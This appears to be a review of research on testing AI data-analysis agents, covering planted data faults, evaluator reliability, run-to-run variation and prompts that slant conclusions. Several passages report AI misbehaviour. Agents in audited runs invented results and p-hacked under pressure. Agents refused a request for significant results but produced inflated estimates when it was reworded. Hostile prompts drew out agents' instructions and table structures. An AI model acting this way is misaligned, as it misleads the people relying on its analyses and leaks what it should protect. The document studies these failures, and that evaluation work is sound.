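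In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool originally returned about 1.43 billion for 2024. AgentCheck replaced this with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini also answered with the 2024 figure. An analyst can make the same mistake with an old copy of a sales table if the only sign of its age is a date in one column.

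Mazumder and Lia then tried remedies on Llama. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its score on timeouts from three of ten to ten of ten. This did not help with outdated values, where the score went from four to three, because a call that returns an old number looks successful. Llama was easier to teach to treat an empty result as a possible fault, and all the remedies together raised its score on empty results from one to seven.

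A difference of a few scenarios between agents shouldn't count for much, because Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but only 72 in the second experiment without any remedy. The team wrote all the silent data faults itself and describes its findings about them as a hypothesis. The pattern is plausible because it held in all five set-ups, but most of the models are small or old.

### Faults the agent can't see

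The census response included its year, so an attentive agent could notice the problem, but sometimes the agent never receives the evidence. In *SARC-DQ*, a working paper by Besanson (2026), Claude models decided how much stock to order based on a price that could be months out of date. The database recorded the price's age, but the models received only the price. No model flagged a data problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a materially wrong order in 60% of the affected cases, and Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, in 62%.

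Neither model could have detected the outdated prices or the silent changes of unit, so this probe tests the harness. An automatic check that compared each price's date with a maximum age caught every outdated price but missed every unit change because it had no rule for units.

An agent can appear robust because it barely uses the data being altered. In an early version of the experiment, which had a vaguer prompt, the agent's orders hardly depended on the price, so a wrong price did no damage. Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield". A second probe, in which the price really changes and the order should change with it, would reveal that the agent was barely using the price.

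### Amazon's comparison of evaluators

Probing produces many transcripts, and someone has to decide which ones contain a failure. At Amazon, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, compared three tools for this job on two supply-chain agents. One agent analyses forecasts of demand, and the other analyses forecasts of when orders will reach a warehouse. The team recorded the agents' runs once and gave the same recordings to each tool, so variation in the agents couldn't affect the comparison:

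- Strands Evals has an LLM judge read the full transcript, including the output of the agent's tools.
- PromptFoo has an LLM judge read the agent's answer plus selected context, such as the SQL query.
- Agenta compares texts by fixed rules, without a language model.

A domain expert labelled 72 test cases and found a failure in 33 of them. In a separate test with 40 cases, the team repeated every evaluation five times to see how often the verdict stayed the same.

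| Tool | Failures caught (of 33) | False alarms (of 39) | Same verdict all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals | 30 | 4 | 82% |
| PromptFoo | 29 | 19 | 92% |
| Agenta | 33 | 39 | 100% |

Agenta caught every failure only because it failed every case. Its verdicts never changed because it follows fixed rules.

The results by type of failure suggest that the information each tool received was decisive, although the three tools also differ in other ways. The two LLM judges each caught 89% of SQL errors, for which PromptFoo also received the query. Of nine tool-use failures, which are hard to detect without the transcript, Strands caught eight and PromptFoo one.

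The 82% is an average over three judge models and several criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Strands always gave the same verdict on whether an answer was faithful to the data. With Qwen3 32B, its verdict on style changed in four out of five cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges aren't stable enough to approve or block a release automatically, but are useful for finding patterns during development.

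### The query that returned zero rows

The team also had Strands generate new questions for the agents, and these exposed a previously unknown bug. The first agent's database divides product records into groups by the last letter of the product's identifier. To find product SKU12345XYZ, the agent has to look in group Z. It tried to extract the letter with `SUBSTR('SKU12345XYZ', -1)`, where −1 means "start from the last character" in some versions of SQL. In Amazon's version, the expression returns an empty string without an error. The agent therefore searched a group that doesn't exist, got zero rows, and told the user it had found no data.

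The bug affects every product question for which the agent extracts the letter this way. The 72 earlier cases didn't reveal it because their questions were about whole categories or products whose letter the agent didn't have to work out. Replacing a category with a product in one of those questions would have revealed it. A check without a reference answer would have too, such as asking for a product from last week's sales list and requiring at least one row.

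The generated tests revealed 24 new failures. Nine came from ordinary questions, and six of these were instances of the zero-row bug. The other 15 came from PromptFoo's hostile prompts, and most of these involved agents disclosing table structures, storage locations or parts of their instructions. The two sets of failures did not overlap, as expected from such different questions.

### What the human reviewer missed

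The expert first passed nine of the 33 failed cases and relabeled them only after an evaluation tool flagged them. Zhang and colleagues report that manual checking missed 12.5%, or nine out of 72, but the 72 includes test cases that didn't fail. The expert missed 27% of the 33 failures.

Four of the nine were misinterpretations. The second agent correctly calculated how well a forecast matched reality, but called the forecast "well-calibrated" when the figures showed systematic bias. The reviewer didn't know the metric well and accepted the explanation. The other five were SQL queries that returned correct results but used a filter that broke the rules for the database. Whether they count as failures depends on whether the evaluator grades the query or the answer.

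Even 27% may be too low, because any error that both the reviewer and the tools missed is still counted as a success. The reviewer also checked every case against five criteria, whereas an ordinary spot check involves reading a few answers and looking for anything odd. If a bug affects 5% of answers and a manager reads 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one contains the bug. If the manager recognises it only half the time, because "no data found" sounds reasonable, the chance of discovering it falls to 40%.

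The revised labels also bias the results in the tools' favour, because the tools' output helped determine what counted as a failure. Without the nine cases, the share of failures that Strands caught falls only slightly, from 91% to 88%.

### Whether altered data are realistic

Planted faults may not resemble the ones users encounter. In the earlier example, whether an order's value was missing had nothing to do with its size. In a real shop, large orders might be missing more often because they are waiting for approval. If all orders average 50 but the missing 5% average 200, the remaining orders average 42.1. Dropping the incomplete rows, which RADAR often counts as the correct repair, would then produce a larger error than treating missing values as zeros does when they are missing at random.

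AgentCheck's simulated errors can also be unrealistic. Repeating the call raised Llama's score on "permission denied" from three to ten, presumably because AgentCheck had altered only one response and the next call went through. A real user who lacks permission will still lack it on the second attempt. DAB's random character swaps in contract numbers may be unrealistic too.

Testing an agent with an unrealistic fault can still be informative. If an agent includes a fare of −1 in an average after a warning about bad values, there is little reason to expect it to handle a less obvious placeholder value better. Passing the test is weaker evidence of robustness, because real faults may be harder to detect.

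Evaluators can also use real faults. Besanson names several public collections for setting the size and frequency of planted faults, including datasets with labelled errors and ALFRED, an archive of earlier versions of US economic statistics. An evaluator could plant an outdated figure from ALFRED and use the revised figure as the reference answer.

A company can do the same with its own incidents. An evaluator could turn OpenAI's logging fault into a probe by taking a clean table of daily usage, deleting all records of one type after a certain date and asking the agent for the monthly total. Deleting only half of those records, and then a tenth, would show how large the gap has to be before the agent mentions it. The control would be a month in which usage really fell, with an explanation in the documents.

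### Faults that nobody thought of

A good score on planted faults can be misleading because someone has to think of a fault before planting it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case from a system that extracts values from technical datasheets. The researchers created 50 runs that had the right value but skipped a necessary step, either navigating the document or cross-checking the value. Grading the values flagged none of these runs, while a detector that looked for the two missing steps flagged all 50. The paper acknowledges that the detector's perfect score was guaranteed, because its rules looked for exactly the steps the researchers had removed.

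Probes can be broader than this. Someone who shuffles the rows and compares the answers only needs to know that the answer should stay the same, so this test can reveal faults that nobody had imagined. A varied set of ordinary questions was enough to trigger the zero-row bug, which nobody had imagined either. Failures found by users or in expert audits widen the range further because they include mistakes that surprised the people who built the agent.

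These methods don't guarantee that every fault will be caught. They will miss an unforeseen fault that leaves all the chosen relations intact, such as zeros in place of missing values.

### How often a failure occurs in use

A search for failures concentrates on cases where the agent is likely to fail, so the failure rate it produces isn't the rate that users experience. Amazon's zero-row bug appeared in six of roughly 20 questions generated for the first agent, but the share of analysts' answers it affects depends on how many of their questions require the agent to extract the letter, which could be 2% or half.

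RADAR's scores depend on the mix of tasks in the same way. In the 2025 figures, o4-mini answered 100% of questions correctly on clean tables and 41% on tables with a logical inconsistency. At those rates, it would answer 94% correctly if one table in ten had an inconsistency, but only 71% if half of them did. A company has to supply these proportions for its own data.

How often each kind of fault appears in a test can decide whether a remedy looks worthwhile. Besanson found that an automatic data check prevented none of the total loss across eight kinds of fault. Without silent changes of unit, which the check couldn't detect, it would have prevented 62%. There are no public data on how often such changes happen, so a company can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to its own case.

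Once a probe has revealed a mistake, measuring how often it happens can be easy. Amazon could search its stored queries for `SUBSTR` with a negative position and count the ones that returned no rows. That would take one database query and would also identify users who had received a wrong answer. A similar search can't find misread calibration figures, so counting those still takes random spot checks by someone who understands the metric.

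## Repeating the analysis: variation across runs, prompts and methods

An agent's failure after a deliberate change is weak evidence that the change caused it if the agent might have failed anyway. Evaluators therefore need to know how much an agent's results vary when the data, the question and the tools stay the same.

### Three runs of the same task

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data warehouse, has run this kind of test on its own agent, CoCo. Its benchmark, data-eng-bench, has 103 tasks on a retail data warehouse with 579 source tables. In each task the agent builds or repairs part of a dbt project, as in ADE-bench. A hidden set of 10 to 50 checks then inspects the resulting tables, and the agent has to pass all of them. Each combination of harness and model attempted every task three times:

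| Harness and model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, Claude Opus 5 | 73.8% | 64.1% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 69.6% | 60.2% | 34% |
| CoCo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 55.3% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% | 49.5% | 22% |
| CoCo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.6% | 40.8% | 18% |

The last column shows the share of tasks that would succeed in all three runs if every run of every task had the same, independent chance of success. For CoCo with Opus 5, that would be 0.738³ = 40%. The actual figure is much higher, so the failures must cluster in the same tasks.

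The published percentages imply that Opus 5 in CoCo succeeded in 228 of 309 runs and solved 66 of the 103 tasks in all three runs. Those 66 tasks account for 198 successes, which leaves 30 among the other 37 tasks. Between 15 and 30 tasks therefore had mixed results, depending on how many were solved twice rather than once, and the remaining 7 to 22 failed every time.

| Result over three runs | Equal, independent chances | CoCo with Opus 5 |
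|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 41 tasks | 66 tasks |
| Mixed | 60 tasks | 15 to 30 tasks |
| Failed every time | 2 tasks | 7 to 22 tasks |

This matters to a user who reruns a query to check it. If every query had the same chance of success and runs were independent, a second run after a failed one would succeed 74% of the time. In Snowflake's test, it would succeed only 19% to 37% of the time. Two failed runs might still give different wrong results, which would also alert the user, but Snowflake doesn't report how often this happened. If failed runs always gave the same wrong result, agreement between two runs would raise the chance that the result is right from 74% to only 76–80%.

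Rerunning an analysis can give a useful warning if the results differ, but matching results are only weak evidence that the answer is correct. A user learns more from a check that could fail for a different reason, such as calculating the same total from another table.

The models also differ in how repeatable their successes are. With Opus 5 in CoCo, 87% of successful runs came from tasks that the agent solved every time, compared with 72% for Sonnet 5. A user who gets a correct result from Sonnet 5 therefore has less reason to expect another if they repeat the task.

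Snowflake reported these figures for its own product, although it has released the benchmark. CoCo's lead over Claude Code with Opus 5 is only about four tasks. Some failed runs may also have been nearly right, because one failed check out of 50 fails the whole task.

### An open question with a definite answer

Snowflake's tasks specify what the agent must build. An agent that has to find out why sales are falling must also decide where to look, so its runs can diverge more. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated supply chain, in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers.

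Some producers in the simulation deliver poor batches of certain products. No column records quality, but customers buy less of a bad product, and shops then order less of it. The agent has to trace the lost sales back through the deliveries and list the combinations of producer and product that caused them. Its score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of combinations in both the agent's list and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If four combinations caused the losses and the agent names three of them plus one incorrect one, it scores 3/5 = 0.6.

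The study covered 15 set-ups from eight model families, most of them with low and high settings for reasoning effort. Each set-up ran five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. The mean score was 0.36. To measure variation, Łabędzki and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the five scores by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). They then combined quality and repeatability in a measure they call business utility:

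business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on all five runs and another scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Both have a mean of 0.5. The first has a CV of 0 and a business utility of 0.5, while the second has a CV of 0.89 and a business utility of 0.07.

| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
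| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.002 |

Each figure in the table is an average over the four conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes GPT-5.2 because its results are steadier. With low effort, its CV of 2 is the highest possible for five runs and occurs only when one run scores above zero and the other four score zero. This must have happened in all four conditions. The successful runs averaged about 0.5, so a user who saw only one of them would have badly overestimated the agent.

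Łabędzki and colleagues count low variation as part of usefulness because users have to check an unstable agent's work every time, which takes up the time the agent was meant to save. They also argue that task ambiguity doesn't explain the variation, since some set-ups reached perfect scores. Most of the agents apparently could not reliably find a workable strategy.

The argument is convincing, but the exact penalty is arbitrary. The numbers 2.25 and 0.88 come from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, and nobody has tested whether managers value data analysis this way. The formula also gives a better result to the agent that scores 0.5 every time, even though that agent may list the same innocent producer on every run. Five runs are few for estimating variation, and the study covers only one business problem. Its results still show how much an average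 can hide, even though the strongest set-up is far ahead of the rest.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Business utility compresses quality and repeatability into one number. Rabanser and colleagues instead keep several aspects of reliability apart, with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
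| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up under tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

Their main finding, that reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of new models, also holds for the latest ones. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, the general-assistance benchmark. Reliability improved somewhat more on the customer-service benchmark. Neither benchmark tests data analysis, but GAIA's open-ended tasks are probably closer to it.

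Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. The order can change the result of a data analysis. For example, if an agent converts dollars to cents before filtering out the missing-value code −999, the code becomes −99900 and the filter misses it.

Predictability may matter most to someone who can't check an answer. Suppose an agent says it is 80% confident in every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well confidence separates successes from failures as the chance that a random successful run has a higher stated confidence than a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 15 agents on the tracker scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Two agents tied for the lowest score, and one of them had the highest accuracy, 80%. A data-analysis agent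 with the same weakness would sound about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

The consistency figures in the first version of the paper are out of date because the team has since corrected the formula. The original formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy by up to 24% of its original value, depending on the agent. Łabędzki and colleagues found little effect on average when they replaced a short prompt with an unambiguous one, as the mean score fell from 0.41 to 0.39. But scores changed noticeably in three of the 15 set-ups, where chance alone would explain about one, so a small average effect can hide larger changes in individual set-ups.

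### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Runs in the supply-chain simulation had a correct producer to name, but many real questions have several defensible answers, and human analysts disagree about them too. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

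Such studies are slow and expensive. One in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026) followed its design in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, using 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, at a cost of $1,558. Each agent worked on about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents worked in isolation because those in trial runs had found and copied each other's work.

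The agents had to estimate how six features of the market changed per year between 2015 and 2024. The table shows three of them. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates:

| Feature | Interquartile range, all agents | Choice that mattered most | Range among agents that made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 points | Value of trades or number of shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
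| Volatility (how much prices fluctuate) | 0.54 points | Logarithms or raw values | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 points | Which statistic, and whether its sign counts | 1.45 to 2.73 |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both results can be right, because if the price of a share rises by 11% in a year and people trade 4.6% fewer shares, the value of the trades rises by about 6%. Agents that chose the same measure got nearly the same result, so carelessness can't explain much of the original spread. For market efficiency, however, no single choice explains the disagreement.

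Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the spread in the agents' results. Written reviews by other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change their measure on at least some questions, but left the overall spread almost unchanged. Next, every agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Within some groups that used the same measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Assuming that all 90 agents that hadn't used shares had used dollars, about 53 agents used dollars afterwards and 97 used shares. The agents had copied the examples without settling which measure suits the question.

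### Agreement that comes from habit

Much of the disagreement among the 150 agents came from differences between the two models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation as their statistic, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7.

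A company that used only Codex agents would see 34 out of 35 report the same kind of answer and might conclude that volume had clearly fallen. But the agreement would reflect the model's tendency to answer that way, and a user who needed the dollar value would consistently get an answer to the wrong question. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), in which two AI agents reached different conclusions from the same data, recommends running any analysis with models from at least two providers. Its evidence comes from a single task, in which the models wrote their code in one attempt without seeing any errors.

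Using models from two providers helps only where the models tend to choose different methods. All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in the original finance study calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice.

Agents can also make the same mistake. In the eye study, the Chat and Code runs all left out the same 184 eyes.

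### Prompts that favour a conclusion

A user's wording can also push an agent towards a particular answer. Bertran and colleagues tested this in 4,946 runs with four models and three datasets: the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the exact quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the chance of a red card, so agents couldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things. The agents then received one of five prompts:

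- a neutral one;
- one that described the hypothesis as implausible;
- one that described it as plausible;
- one that asked for analyses supporting the hypothesis, within normal research practice;
- one that openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher on the voter survey, and 66 points higher on the programming trial, when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. A manager who says "find me evidence that the campaign worked" is therefore more of a problem than one who says "I think the campaign worked".

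A second AI agent audited each transcript and rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or used invalid methods. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with the first three prompts, 53% of those in which the analyst was asked for supporting analyses and 57% of those in which it was encouraged to p-hack. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts but didn't remove it, because some slanted runs used methods the auditor considered sound.

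The share of runs that were defensible is uncertain. Overall, 67% passed the audit in the March 2026 version of the paper, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites 86% from the same study. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have been lenient towards its own style when auditing. *ForkSCOPE* also notes that about a third of 1,120 analytical choices did not fit the study's list of categories, so an audit that checks only the listed choices could miss an important one.

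When repeating an analysis takes little effort, slanted results are easy to produce even without a slanted prompt. Suppose 20% of an agent's valid runs support a hypothesis. If the runs are independent, someone who runs the agent ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one supporting report, and could show a manager only that report. Every step in its transcript could be correct, so a reader would have to know about the other nine runs to see the problem.

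### Slanted reports of a fixed result

A slanted prompt can distort the report even when the analysis is already finished. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model a ready-made summary of statistical results and asked what it showed. They used four summaries and four prompts, with 30 responses for each combination. An LLM judge that knew the correct interpretation decided whether the model's conclusion was wrong:

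| What the data show | Neutral | Asks for honesty | Asks for harsh criticism | Asks for signs of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect that another variable explains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with enough data to tell | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, with too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Under harsh criticism, the model treated a real effect as suspect, for example because the results were too uniform. The 100% in the last row is more surprising, because the prompt asked for signs of an effect, yet most responses said the study had shown there was none. The study had too little data to show either. A shop that tests a discount on 24 customers and sees no clear change could make the same mistake and abandon a discount that works.

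Balani and Panda describe the errors as concentrated in two combinations, but the 70% in the last row is also high. All 30 responses in a cell interpret the same summary, so the study covers only four examples. Critical prompts might cause fewer errors with other real effects. The judge may also have counted one-sided criticism as an error when the prompt had asked for it. The model did no analysis of its own, so the results apply only to the last step of an agent's work.

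Balani and Panda also summarise a study by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents analysed four published datasets that showed little or no effect. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. When the researchers described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated where the research design left more choices open. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a more tactful request.

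### What an agent should report

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to let only the evidence shape the conclusion. Variation between runs can come from a failure of either, or from neither, if the question leaves a legitimate choice open. The right report depends on the cause:

| Why the results differ | Example | What the agent should report |
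|---|---|---|
| Some runs contain a mistake | Sales are 600 in one run and 800 in another, because a join counted an order twice | 600, after finding the mistake |
| The question leaves a choice open | Trading volume rose in dollars and fell in shares | Both figures and the choice that separates them, or a question to the user |
| The user wanted a particular answer | One of ten analyses supports the campaign | All ten results, and how the agent chose the analyses |

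In the first case, reporting a range is wrong because "between 600 and 800" suggests that 700 is possible, when the orders add up to exactly 600. In the second case, an average would be just as misleading, because the 6.1% rise is in the value of trades and the 4.6% fall is in the number of shares traded. The agent could say, "People traded fewer shares each year, but the value of the trades rose because the price did." If the question is about "active customers" and the firm has four definitions of the term, the agent should ask which one the user means, or state its choice and say how much the others would change the count.

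An agent can often find out which case applies by fixing one choice and repeating the analysis. If all runs then agree, as they nearly did for trading volume, that choice caused the disagreement, though someone still has to decide whether each option suits the question. If the runs still differ, another choice or a mistake is causing the remaining differences. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, and the estimates clustered around that team's result, so the details the team left out evidently mattered little.

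Gao and Xiao turned this into a procedure for published research. One agent reproduces the original result, and another lists the choices an analyst could have made differently. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone knows its result. Further agents run the remaining combinations and check the code. The procedure reports the share of analyses that keep the direction of the published effect, the share in which the effect is also statistically significant, and the choices that matter most. In one paper, the conclusion depended heavily on how the outcome was defined, holding in 58% of analyses with the published definition and 2% with another.

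The median cost was $56 per paper across ten papers. The direction of the main effect usually held, but its statistical significance often didn't, and two conclusions held in none of the accepted analyses. Because there were only ten papers, and only five were chosen at random, these results can't show how common this is in published research.

Mistakes are also harder to tell apart from legitimate choices than the table suggests. Of the 1,857 options the agents listed, the validating agent rated 952 as valid, 281 as invalid and 624 as questionable. The shares also count every analysis equally, so ten nearly identical variants outweigh one that takes a different approach. If the agent that lists the options omits an important one, all the analyses can reach the same wrong conclusion.
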